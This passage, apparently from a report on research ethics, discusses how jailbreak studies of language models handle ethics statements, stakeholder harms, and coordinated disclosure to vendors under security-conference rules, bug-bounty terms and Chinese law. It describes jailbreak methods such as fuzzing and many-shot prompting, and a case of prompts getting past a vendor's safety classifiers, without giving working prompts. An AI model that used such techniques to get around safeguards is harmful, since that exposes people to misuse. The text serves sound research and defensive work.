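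The 51% and 73% figures come from samples too different to establish that language-processing researchers are more conscientious. Lent and colleagues selected papers on attacks and defenses, which raise obvious ethical questions, while the larger survey included papers on all topics, even pure cryptography. The two studies also covered different years and used different coding rules. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recorded disclosure to vendors separately from ethics, so a paper could describe responsible disclosure and still count as having no ethics discussion. Lent and colleagues also picked their papers from search results sorted by relevance, so 51% may not hold for the field as a whole.

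A fair comparison would take attacks on language models from both groups of venues in the same year and have the same people code them. Neither survey did this. Lent and colleagues didn't include jailbreaks in their search terms, and Sri Ramulu and colleagues don't report a separate figure for them. The surveys do show that papers in both groups of venues often didn't mention ethics. The 51% figure is in some ways more worrying, because those papers were about attacks or defenses and half of them still didn't mention ethics.

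### A stakeholder analysis for a fuzzing study

USENIX set out four steps for its 2026 appendix. Authors identify everyone the research might affect, describe the possible impacts on each, explain what they did to reduce the harm and what harm remains, and separately justify doing the research and publishing it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that publication needs its own justification because a paper can help malicious actors by revealing tools and methods, even if the research itself hurt nobody.

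Take the team from the worked threat model, which plans to try 100 questions on models from three vendors, with up to 500 queries per question. Its analysis might begin like this:

| Stakeholder | Harm during the study | Harm after publication | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Computing costs, staff time spent on alerts | New attacks on their products, bad publicity | Fewer queries, advance warning |
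| Other users | Slower service if the load is heavy | More refusals of harmless requests if a vendor overcorrects | Spreading queries over time |
| Possible victims of misuse | None, if the outputs stay private | Fraud or abuse by people who copy the method | Limits on what the team releases |
| The researchers | Disturbing text, closed accounts | Legal trouble | Freedom to opt out, legal advice |

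If every search ran to its limit, the team would send 150,000 queries, about as many as Yu and colleagues sent while developing templates for LLM-Fuzzer. The team can't rely on that precedent alone, because USENIX doesn't accept a similar earlier experiment as sufficient justification. It also wants researchers to look for less intrusive methods, even if those are harder.

A team could test prompts on open-weight models first, as an attacker avoiding bans might, and send only the best ones to the vendors' models. But the team would then have to rewrite its threat model to match, and its results would no longer show how well a direct search works against them.

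Terms of service are a problem for almost any jailbreak study, because a successful experiment has probably broken the vendor's rules unless the vendor gave permission. USENIX doesn't prohibit this, but authors must at least have weighed the risks and concluded that breaking the terms was appropriate in their case. They may leave their reasoning out of the paper. This is understandable, since a written admission could be used against them, but it prevents readers from judging the reasoning.

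It is easy to forget the researchers who have to read the output. The four people who labeled responses for LLM-Fuzzer each handled roughly 640 per day, if they divided the work evenly. Not all the responses were harmful, but the questions were designed to produce harmful ones. USENIX expects teams to explain how they looked after their members' wellbeing and to make sure that the most junior people could make their own decisions. This matters in a university laboratory, where the person labeling the responses may be a student whose supervisor wants the paper finished.

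An automated judge reduces the number of responses people have to read, but they still need to read some to check the judge. Zhu and colleagues found a judge's errors by reading only a few dozen responses, so asking team members to read a small random sample, with the option to decline, seems a reasonable compromise between wellbeing and rigor.

Possible victims are the hardest group to deal with because the team can't identify them or ask for their consent, and has little basis for estimating their number. USENIX suggests weighing harms against benefits, considering individual rights, or both, but the two approaches can lead to different decisions. A team that weighs outcomes might publish so that vendors can improve their models. A team that starts from rights might object to exposing strangers to a risk they never accepted, although it could also argue that a vendor's customers have a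 right to know about the weakness. If the approaches conflict, the team should explain which one it followed and why, and defend its assumptions.

The argument in such papers depends mostly on the assumption that attackers could find the method anyway. This is more plausible for a modest improvement on a public fuzzer than for a new kind of attack. But a paper that gives attackers little they didn't already have may also give vendors little, which would reduce the benefit of publication along with the harm. If a team plays down the method's novelty in the ethics appendix but stresses it in the introduction, it needs to explain the inconsistency.

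USENIX also does not allow researchers who foresee a harm to go ahead anyway and then write advice on how others could avoid it. In some cases the right decision is not to do the study or not to publish it.

### What the case papers wrote

Most of the case papers predate these requirements. MasterKey, LLM-Fuzzer and "Do Anything Now" all appeared in 2024, when an ethics discussion was optional, so they are among the 1,154 papers in Sri Ramulu and colleagues' survey. PAPILLON appeared in 2025, the first year USENIX required an ethics section in every paper. MetaBreak appeared at the 2026 IEEE symposium, which had an ethics committee.

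Yu and colleagues reported that LLM-Fuzzer didn't need approval from an ethics board. Shen and colleagues reported that their board didn't regard "Do Anything Now" as human-subjects research, because they used public data and didn't interact with anyone. Both conclusions are probably correct about what ethics boards cover. Mentioning a board at all puts the two papers in a small minority, since Sri Ramulu and colleagues found only 52 papers without human subjects that did so.

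But the board's answer resolves few of the ethical questions a jailbreak study raises. USENIX warns that boards aren't expected to understand security research or its customs, and that approval doesn't replace an ethical analysis. The Linux case shows why. For LLM-Fuzzer, a board concerned with human subjects would have no particular reason to consider the vendors' costs or the people a working jailbreak might harm. It might not even ask about the four people reading the responses, because they were researchers, not participants.

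Shen and colleagues went beyond the board's decision by briefly weighing harm against benefit. They acknowledged that showing how models produce harmful content could encourage misuse, but argued that raising awareness mattered more because vendors and researchers could use the findings to build better safeguards. This argument is easier to make for their paper than for a fuzzer, because they studied prompts that people were already sharing, whereas LLM-Fuzzer and PAPILLON generate new ones.

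### Whether the statements do any good

Several of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed think that compulsory statements become a ritual. Two junior researchers said they copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section. One senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which make people less secure by leading them to reuse passwords. A program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the requirement, mainly because of desk rejections over formalities. Others pointed out that few submissions had ever raised serious concerns, so the requirement burdened everyone because of the conduct of a few.

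Inconsistent rules make this worse. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines every year, and one had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds, only for it to appear at another. Authors who have to rewrite their ethics statement for each new template will naturally start to treat it as paperwork.

The main reply is that the authors who most need to think about ethics often don't realize that it applies to them. The Linux researchers didn't understand at first that they were experimenting on people. A compulsory section might reach authors like that, who would skip an optional one. More than half of the interviewees also said that writing the section helped them to reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX 2025 than for any other conference. Supporters add that the requirement adds little work, since a paper with no ethical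 issues needs only a short explanation.

Interviews with twenty volunteers can't establish how common copying or reflection is, and people who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. Ben Stock, who co-wrote the study, also co-chaired the 2026 USENIX conference, which had the strictest rule, although the study covers the complaints at length.

Some interviewees suggested a checklist like the one at NeurIPS. It would reduce rejections over formalities, but it wouldn't obviously produce more thought, because ticking a box takes even less effort than copying a paragraph. The password comparison is a fair argument against rejecting papers over the title of an appendix, but a weaker one against asking for the analysis. Lent and colleagues found 41 papers that didn't discuss ethics, which suggests that even people who work on attacks don't reliably raise the subject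 unprompted.

Reviewers can usually tell a useful ethics statement from boilerplate by checking for facts about the particular study. "We followed ethical guidelines" could appear in any paper, and Sri Ramulu and colleagues found some papers that mentioned following guidelines without naming them. A useful statement in a fuzzing paper would give the number of queries sent to live services, explain who read the harmful responses and whether they could refuse, and identify something the team changed or left out because of its ethics analysis.

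## Disclosure to vendors: the rules and what papers report

Many papers call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure", though people in industry prefer the first term, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues note. It has four steps:

1. Discovery: researchers find a flaw, check that they can reproduce it and work out which products have it.
2. Private report: they send the vendor enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If it affects many companies, they can go through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.
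3. Time to fix: the vendor investigates and repairs the flaw or limits the damage, often by an agreed date.
4. Publication: the researchers, the vendor or both describe the flaw and tell users how to protect themselves.

Publishing too early gives attackers a flaw that nobody has fixed, but staying silent is also dangerous because an attacker may find the flaw independently. USENIX cites both risks in arguing that researchers should start the disclosure process as early as possible.

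Peer review complicates disclosure because several strangers read a paper months before it appears. Lent and colleagues retell a dilemma from earlier work on research ethics, in which a reviewer who works for a software company receives an anonymous manuscript describing a severe flaw in that company's product. Warning the employer would protect its customers but break the confidentiality of review. The reviewer wouldn't face this choice if the authors had told the company before submitting.

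### The rules at the four conferences

| Call for papers | When the vendor should hear | What authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX 2026 | As soon as researchers find the flaw, and before submission unless they justify a delay | Whom they told and any outcome |
| USENIX 2027 | No rule in the call, which refers authors to the 2026 guidelines | No separate requirement |
| IEEE 2025 | 45 to 90 days before publication | Steps taken or planned |
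| IEEE 2026 (revised) and 2027 | Preferably before submission, and no later than the rebuttal deadline | Steps taken or planned, with reasons for any delay |
| CCS 2026 | No date of its own, but it follows the USENIX 2026 ethics policy | Steps to reduce harm, such as disclosure |
| NDSS 2027 | No date | Disclosure, or at least a plan, for a potentially high-impact flaw |

USENIX had the strictest timetable in 2026. Authors had to tell the vendor before submission or make a convincing case that waiting was in the best interest of users or people in general. Reviewers could reject a paper if its authors did neither. The 2025 rule, which Cranor and colleagues quote, was almost identical but also allowed reviewers to ask for a revision. USENIX dropped major revisions for 2026, so authors had less chance to fix an omission.

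This rule may no longer be binding in 2027. USENIX refers authors to the 2026 guidelines only for examples and resources, which sounds more like advice than an obligation. But a team that ignored the old rule would still risk rejection on ethical grounds.

The IEEE symposium has moved in the other direction. In its 2025 call for papers, the committee said that giving vendors 45 to 90 days' notice before publication was consistent with authors' ethical obligations. It cited the policy of CERT, a coordinating body for security flaws, for the lower figure and that of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, for the upper one. Authors could submit a paper before telling the vendor. The committee would consider a longer wait only in exceptional cases, such as when a vendor had shown convincingly that the flaw was previously unknown and would take longer to fix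 fully.

By the second round of submissions for 2026, IEEE had replaced this window with the rebuttal deadline. Authors who can't meet it must email the chairs as soon as possible. The 2027 call keeps the rule. Because IEEE reviewers can't accept a paper conditionally, they can treat a missing disclosure as a reason for rejection.

The new deadline gives vendors about as much time as the old window did. In the second round for 2026, written rebuttals were due on February 17 and final papers on April 17, and the symposium opened on May 18. A team that told the vendor on the day rebuttals were due would have given it 59 days before the final paper was due and 90 days before the symposium. The main change is that reviewers can now find out, before they decide on a paper, whether its authors have told the vendor.

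USENIX's rule gives vendors more time before publication if authors keep the work private. Second-round papers for 2026 were due on February 5, and the conference published them on August 12, more than six months later. First-round papers could appear online from mid-January, about four and a half months after submission, but authors could request an embargo until August.

Preprints can remove most of this time, and USENIX and IEEE both let authors post one during review. Neither call sets a minimum interval between the private report and a preprint, so a team could tell a vendor on Monday, post a preprint on Tuesday and submit on Wednesday without missing either conference's deadline. This would go against the reasons for the rules, since USENIX wants vendors to have time to fix flaws and IEEE expects authors to avoid needless harm to users. The preprint of LLM-Fuzzer appeared 11 months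 before the conference paper, so a vendor told only shortly before the conference would have heard months after the work was public.

ACM CCS lists responsible disclosure as an example of the harm-reduction steps that belong in an ethics section. Researchers submitting to CCS would be wise to meet the USENIX 2026 deadline too, since CCS follows that policy. The NDSS Symposium requires the least, because its rule covers only potentially high-impact flaws and a plan to disclose can be enough. A team that considers its jailbreak minor might reasonably decide that the rule doesn't apply, although reviewers could disagree.

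Disclosure is a good example of the inconsistency that researchers complained about to Hantke and colleagues. Hantke and colleagues also mention an earlier proposal for a common disclosure guideline, a set of self-assessment questions that ethics boards could adopt. Such a guideline would help authors who submit a paper to IEEE after USENIX rejects it.

### Applying the rules to a fuzzing study

If a team had found its first working jailbreak on October 1, 2025, USENIX would have expected it to tell the vendor immediately. A team submitting to IEEE's second round could have waited 139 days, until February 17, 2026, if its submission explained the delay and its plan for disclosure.

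The phrase "as soon as they are discovered" is hard to apply to fuzzing, because a fuzzer may produce a working prompt in the first hour and hundreds more over the following weeks. The judge may have wrongly marked the first one as a success, and the vendor can learn little about the method from a single prompt. A sensible reading is that the team should report once it has checked some successes by hand and can describe what they have in common. Waiting until the final results table is finished would be much harder to defend.

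The team may worry that if it reports early, the vendor will change its model or filters partway through the experiment, and later success rates won't be comparable with earlier ones. That would weaken the study, but USENIX's test is about the interests of users. To justify waiting, the team would have to argue that a complete study would protect people better than a quick partial report. It could avoid much of the problem by reporting early and finishing the experiments on a fixed version of the model, if the vendor offers one.

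Disclosure also becomes harder as the number of vendors grows. Lent and colleagues point out that researchers can easily run an experiment on more models, whereas disclosure depends on personal contact with each organization. Fuzzing adds to the difficulty because the prompts it finds often work on other models too. A team that tests three vendors' models may have found a weakness in a dozen others, and if it tells only those three, the rest will learn about it from the paper. A coordinating body could pass the report on to the other vendors.

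Open-weight models also need a different approach, because anyone may be running a copy and the organization that released the model may no longer maintain it. Lent and colleagues recommend making a best effort to reach the provider, for example by opening an issue on the platform that hosts the model or emailing the accompanying paper's authors. Attackers can also read a public issue, so email is the better first step if the report contains working prompts.

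### Rules at ML and NLP venues

No ML or NLP venue is known to have had an equivalent rule. When Cranor and colleagues advised computing conferences in 2024 to consider disclosure policies, both of their examples came from security conferences. They used examples they had come across and didn't search exhaustively, so they could have missed a policy, and a venue could have adopted one since.

The ML and NLP venues have rules that might prompt a disclosure. Authors can answer a checklist question about risks or safeguards by saying that they warned a vendor, but the question doesn't specify whom to tell or by when, and they could answer it fully by discussing only misuse. Lent and colleagues also mention the ACM Code of Ethics, which they expect authors at major venues to follow, but they find it too general to settle every case.

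They recommend that language-processing researchers contact the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before any publication and say in the paper that they did so. This is close to IEEE's old window. It suits jailbreak research better than a conference deadline does, because "any publication" includes a preprint.

### What the two surveys counted

Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 257 of the 1,154 papers published at the four security conferences in 2024 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities.

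| Conference, 2024 | Papers | Mention disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 416 | 118 | 28% |
| NDSS | 140 | 33 | 24% |
| IEEE | 269 | 54 | 20% |
| CCS | 329 | 52 | 16% |
| Total | 1,154 | 257 | 22% |

CCS had the lowest share and was the only one of the four conferences whose 2024 call didn't mention expectations for disclosure. As with ethics discussions, the cause could be either the weaker guidance or a different mix of subjects.

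The 22% figure is not a compliance rate, because many of the papers had no flaw to report. The rate among papers that found a flaw in somebody's product must be higher, perhaps much higher. The researchers' coding scheme had categories for papers that discuss a vulnerability and for those that include no disclosure, but their published tables give only the number that mention disclosure.

Lent and colleagues found no explicit declaration of coordinated disclosure in the 80 papers they examined on security in language processing. They checked the footnotes and the sections most likely to mention it, then searched for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". They could have missed a vague or unusually worded statement, but they probably didn't miss dozens.

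If 22% of such papers normally mentioned disclosure, the odds that none of 80 randomly chosen papers would do so are far below one in a million, so bad luck can't explain the gap. The papers' subjects might explain it. Many of the 80 tested older models such as BERT and RoBERTa, or models that the researchers had trained themselves, which have no vendor to warn. Some also proposed defenses, which may not have exposed any new weakness.

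These explanations don't cover every paper. Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa were still widely used, so Lent and colleagues regard them as possible candidates for disclosure. Some papers in the sample also used newer proprietary models, including OpenAI's, without stating whether anyone had contacted the company. Those cases are the hardest to explain, because the vendor was easy to identify. Even so, an author may have contacted the vendor without mentioning it in the paper. The survey measured only what papers reported, and papers will report disclosure less often when the venue doesn't ask about it.

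Lent and colleagues also give a counterexample from outside their sample. Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI about an attack that extracted part of a commercial language model, and released their paper after the company had responded and reduced the risk. The attack wasn't a jailbreak, but the case includes all four steps of coordinated disclosure.

### What jailbreak papers report

Neither survey covers jailbreaks separately, so the evidence has to come from individual papers. MasterKey, LLM-Fuzzer and "Do Anything Now" all report disclosure to vendors. So does *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, USENIX Security 2025), which describes a jailbreak that escalates over several messages.

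Papers from the other group of venues do the same. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, preprint) introduced GCG. *Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, 2023, NeurIPS) examined why safety training fails. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024, ACL) studied persuasive rephrasing. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024, NeurIPS), from Anthropic, showed that a long series of examples in a single prompt could make a model less likely to refuse.

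| Paper | Whom the researchers told | When | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasterKey (NDSS) | The chatbot providers | Promptly after successful attacks | – |
| LLM-Fuzzer (preprint version) | Organizations behind the closed models | Before publication | – |
| "Do Anything Now" (CCS) | The vendors concerned | – | – |
| Russinovich and co-authors (USENIX Security) | All affected organizations | Before publication | Microsoft, the authors' employer, updated its own products |
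| Zou and colleagues (preprint) | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | Before publication | – |
| Wei and colleagues (NeurIPS) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Before publication | Both acknowledged the work |
| Zeng and colleagues (ACL) | Meta and OpenAI | Before publication | – |
| Anil and colleagues (NeurIPS) | Other AI developers | Before publication | Anthropic added defenses to its own systems |

A dash means the disclosure statement doesn't give that detail. The papers were hand-picked from those that report a disclosure, so readers can use them to compare disclosure statements, but not to estimate how many jailbreak papers omit one or which group of venues omits them more often.

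Half of these papers show that disclosure also happens outside security conferences. Zou and colleagues warned four companies about work they first released as a preprint, which no program committee had to approve. Zeng and colleagues published at ACL, the kind of venue where Lent and colleagues found no declarations. Wei and colleagues come closest to the standard USENIX set for 2026, since they named the companies and reported the outcome, but their paper appeared at NeurIPS three years earlier.

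"Do Anything Now" is a different kind of exception. Shen and colleagues reported a disclosure at CCS in 2024, when the conference's call for papers stated no expectation about disclosure, so its written rules can't explain why they disclosed. They may have followed the custom of their field or the rules of another conference they had considered.

Where the authors work may matter as much as the venue. Microsoft and Anthropic could change their own products without waiting for an outsider's report to reach the right person, and their staff are likely to know people at competing companies. A university team may have only a public reporting form. This difference could also affect what the papers report about vendors' responses. The only two papers that report a change to a product came from companies that could make it themselves.

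Without the vendors' responses, it is difficult to judge whether disclosure protected anyone. An acknowledgment shows that a company received the report, but not that the company changed anything. "We disclosed our findings to the vendors" could describe months of joint work or a single unanswered email. To tell the difference, a reader would need the date of the report, the vendor's reply and the results of repeating the attack after any fix.

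## Whether a jailbreak can be reported like a software flaw

When a vendor doesn't answer a jailbreak report, it may have ignored the report, or it may have read it and found nothing it could fix. Disclosure rules were made for software, where a report usually leads to a patch. The reasons that USENIX gives for its 2026 rule rest on four premises:

1. Someone is responsible for the flaw.
2. Researchers can reach them.
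3. They can fix the flaw, or at least reduce the danger, in a reasonable time.
4. Keeping the flaw private until then protects people.

All four usually hold for a bug in a well-maintained program. With jailbreaks, the answer depends on the model and the attack.

### Who should hear about it

The vendor is clearly the responsible party for a commercial chatbot, because it trained the model and runs the filters around it. A chatbot is also easier to update than most software, since customers don't have to install anything.

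A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. Lent and colleagues describe a similar problem with LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The dataset's creators took it offline, but models already trained on it were still in use, and each model's provider had to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk. Lent and colleagues argue that disclosure was still worthwhile because it let those providers make an informed decision.

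A company that runs an open-weight model behind its customer-service chatbot probably can't retrain the model, but it can add a filter or switch to another one. A public warning would help this company, but a private report to the original developer would help only if the developer passed it on.

When a jailbreak works on many vendors' models, the nearest thing to a coordinating body may be a commercial program. 0DIN runs a bug bounty for generative AI, paying outsiders to report flaws, and tests models against a catalog of known jailbreaks. In *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 0DIN counted eleven that worked on a single new Anthropic model. 0DIN has a commercial interest in finding many, but a shared catalog does help address jailbreaks that affect many vendors in a way that separate emails to each vendor don't.

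### What a vendor can fix

Vendors can block a single prompt quickly, but a fuzzer will produce another. To stop the technique, they need to retrain the model or build a filter that recognizes the whole family of prompts. Removing the underlying weakness is even harder. Lent and colleagues note that a flaw may be endemic to a model, or retraining may cost too much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

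The same post describes an unusually fast repair. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller models that check conversations and block dangerous cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon told Anthropic first and that Amazon's chief executive also discussed the matter with US officials.

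On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By June 30 it had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls.

A vendor can act on a jailbreak report within three weeks, and can block a technique as well as a prompt. But no university team could put that kind of pressure on a vendor. The repair also had a drawback that a good software patch avoids, because the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often.

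Even a 99% block rate may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a vendor can close the account long before the 500th attempt. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, a vendor that wants to show it has fixed a jailbreak found by fuzzing should report how the fix holds up against repeated attempts.

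People also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including older and smaller ones, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, called the government's response "way out of line" with its contents (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, because a jailbreak matters less if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

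### Whether secrecy protects anyone

Attackers can move quickly once a flaw is public. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. If a patch exists by then, people who have installed it are safe.

A jailbreak seldom has such a clear turning point. The vendor may have made the attack harder, but the paper still explains the method to people who can try it on every other model. If the prompts are already circulating online, as those in "Do Anything Now" were, withholding them protects nobody. Secrecy is most useful for a new technique that the vendor can filter within weeks.

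After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale combines scores on four measures into a level from 0 to 4. The last column below is a rough guess at how an academic fuzzer would do.

| Measure | What it asks | An academic fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Zero if the answers are easy to find elsewhere |
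| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | Possibly high |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort and skill does it take to use? | Unclear: many attempts, but a program makes them |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Low while the report is private, high after publication |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts only as information, the lowest level, however often it works. A jailbreak that succeeds 99% of the time on questions a search engine could answer would therefore get that level. This is a harsh standard for much of the academic literature, though the scale covers only cyberattacks, not other harms such as harassment.

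The scale also shows where vendors' and researchers' interests diverge. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, so publishing it can raise its severity. Assessors can also raise the severity level if no near-term mitigation exists. A vendor may therefore most want to keep secret the jailbreaks it can't fix soon, for which a 90-day delay achieves the least.

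### Where vendors accept jailbreak reports

The large US vendors are easy to contact, but most of their public bounty programs exclude ordinary jailbreaks.

| Program | Jailbreaks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions | Open to applicants |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks, up to $50,000 | Private; requires a non-disclosure agreement |
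| Anthropic's public bug bounty (May 2026 policy) | Excluded; reports go to an email address | Disclosure of security flaws only after written confirmation |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 program (mid-2026) | Potential cybersecurity jailbreaks | Submission through HackerOne |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program (October 2025) | Excluded; reports go through feedback tools in the product | – |

A universal jailbreak is one that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behavior. HackerOne is a company that runs bounty programs for others.

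Kotsovinos and Flynn's *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025) announced Google's AI bug bounty program. Google encourages people to report jailbreaks but doesn't consider a reward program the right way to handle problems with content, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from its safety program if they only produce rude language or information that a search engine could easily find. It may still pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI thus requires that a flaw be fixable, and a general weakness in safety training exposed by a fuzzer would be unlikely to meet that condition easily.

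The same program does accept prompt injections that hijack somebody else's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. Those attacks have an identifiable victim, which the simplest jailbreaks lack.

OpenAI offers higher rewards for conventional flaws than for jailbreaks. Its maximum for exceptional critical findings, reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), is more than three times its reward for a universal biological jailbreak (OpenAI, 2026).

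Vendors pay for jailbreaks when they want to test a particular defense. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a prototype that 183 outside testers tried to jailbreak, using ten forbidden questions on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. A later program, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, covered classifiers that the company hadn't yet deployed. In these programs the vendor chooses the questions and hears about weaknesses before the public can exploit them. The vendor gets less from a university team that tests a mixed list of forbidden questions on a finished product.

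For academics, confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than money. Before signing OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement, a researcher needs to know whether they can still publish a paper. Researchers can't rely on HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* to answer this for its clients' programs, because each client's own policy takes precedence.

In its public bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell third parties about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for that confirmation, so a team with a conference deadline could be left waiting. Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, which matters for attacks that work on many models.

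These terms were written for flaws in infrastructure and code, and it isn't clear how far they apply to a jailbreak sent by email. A fuzzing study would fit them badly in any case:

- Researchers must test for the sole purpose of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic, whereas academics also want to publish.
- They may not use tools that generate substantial traffic, and a fuzzer may send thousands of queries.
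- They may not retain data they collect, but a team has to save the model's responses to check its judge.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith, and it alone decides who has done so. A cautious team would ask for written permission before starting. It might also ask where to send the report, since Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives a different email address for jailbreaks than the bounty policy does.

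### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to two protections for good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbor would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. Jailbreak researchers need the second as much as the first, because a suspended account can end a study even if the company never sues.

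*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a reporting process that covers more than security vulnerabilities. Developers would document more fully what a model is meant to do, and an independent panel would help settle disputes over reports. This process would suit jailbreaks because the vendor currently decides both what its policy forbids and whether a violation matters.

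*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. It cites jailbreaks that transfer between vendors as one reason for the shared system.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals, though not necessarily because of them. Anthropic's legal promise resembles the safe harbor, but its bounty policy doesn't promise to leave researchers' accounts open. The draft severity scale would give vendors a common vocabulary, and Anthropic attributes the need for one to the Fable 5 episode. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government about significant jailbreaks and to join a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. These arrangements link vendors with each other and with the government, but a professor with a new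 fuzzer still has to contact each vendor separately.

Lent and colleagues note that under the US Justice Department's 2022 guidelines, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that no statute contains this exemption. Much of this research may therefore be unlawful but go unprosecuted. A vendor can still sue, so its own promise not to do so also matters.

### Researchers in China

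Chinese researchers have another set of rules to consider. The *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which three Chinese authorities issued in July 2021, took effect that September. They apply to makers of hardware and software in China, to network operators, and to people who look for or publish vulnerabilities. Article 9 contains several restrictions on publication:

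- Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before the product's provider has offered a remedy. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess it with the provider and report to the industry and public security ministries.
- They may not publish or supply tools made specifically for exploiting vulnerabilities to endanger network security.
- They may not give unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organizations or individuals, except the product's provider.

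Providers must report vulnerabilities in their products to China's industry ministry within two days of learning of them. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an analysis for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso traced how such reports can reach bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. A foreign vendor that does business in China might therefore have reason to worry about what it must report.

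The provisions don't define "vulnerability", so it is unclear whether they cover jailbreaks. They might, because a chatbot is software that a company supplies over a network, and a jailbreak defeats one of its protections. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also make providers responsible for illegal content that their services produce, which gives regulators a reason to care about jailbreaks. But the provisions are about network security and were written for flaws that have a remedy. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text also doesn't break into anyone's system. The provisions would more plausibly cover a jailbreak that makes an AI agent misuse its access to a database.

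If jailbreaks do count, a team in Wuhan could tell OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT, because OpenAI is the provider. It could not freely send the same details to another US company or to CISA. Submitting the paper to a conference abroad might also be a problem, since foreign reviewers would read about an unpublished flaw. If OpenAI never released a fix, the rules, read literally, would block publication indefinitely unless the ministries agreed.

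Researchers at Chinese universities have nonetheless continued to publish jailbreak papers, including MasterKey and PAPILLON, at conferences abroad. This suggests that the authorities either don't read the provisions so broadly or haven't chosen to enforce them that way. These earlier publications don't give the next team any legal protection. A careful team should ask its university's lawyers before submitting and send each vendor only the details that concern that vendor's products.

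### Symbolic or useful

There is a good case that disclosing jailbreaks is largely symbolic. Vendors exclude most of them from public bounties, can't fully fix them, and know that the paper will appear anyway. A report containing five prompts lets the vendor block only those five, and if the model is open-weight and nobody maintains it, even those can't be blocked. Disclosure in such cases mainly shows that researchers follow their field's customs.

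The argument for early notice is that even a partial defense protects people. Anthropic's new classifier is the clearest evidence, although the report came from a large company and the government had intervened. OpenAI reduced the risk that Carlini and colleagues reported, but their attack wasn't a jailbreak. Public accounts of a vendor changing its product because of a university's jailbreak report are hard to find. Vendors may act on such reports without saying so, but researchers can't cite private repairs as proof that disclosure works.

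Early notice seems worth the small effort when a vendor controls the model and the technique is new. It would be more useful if researchers privately shared the fuzzer along with a few prompts. The vendor could generate thousands of examples to train a filter, then run the fuzzer again to test whether the filter stops prompts that were not in its training data.

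## Sharing code while withholding prompts

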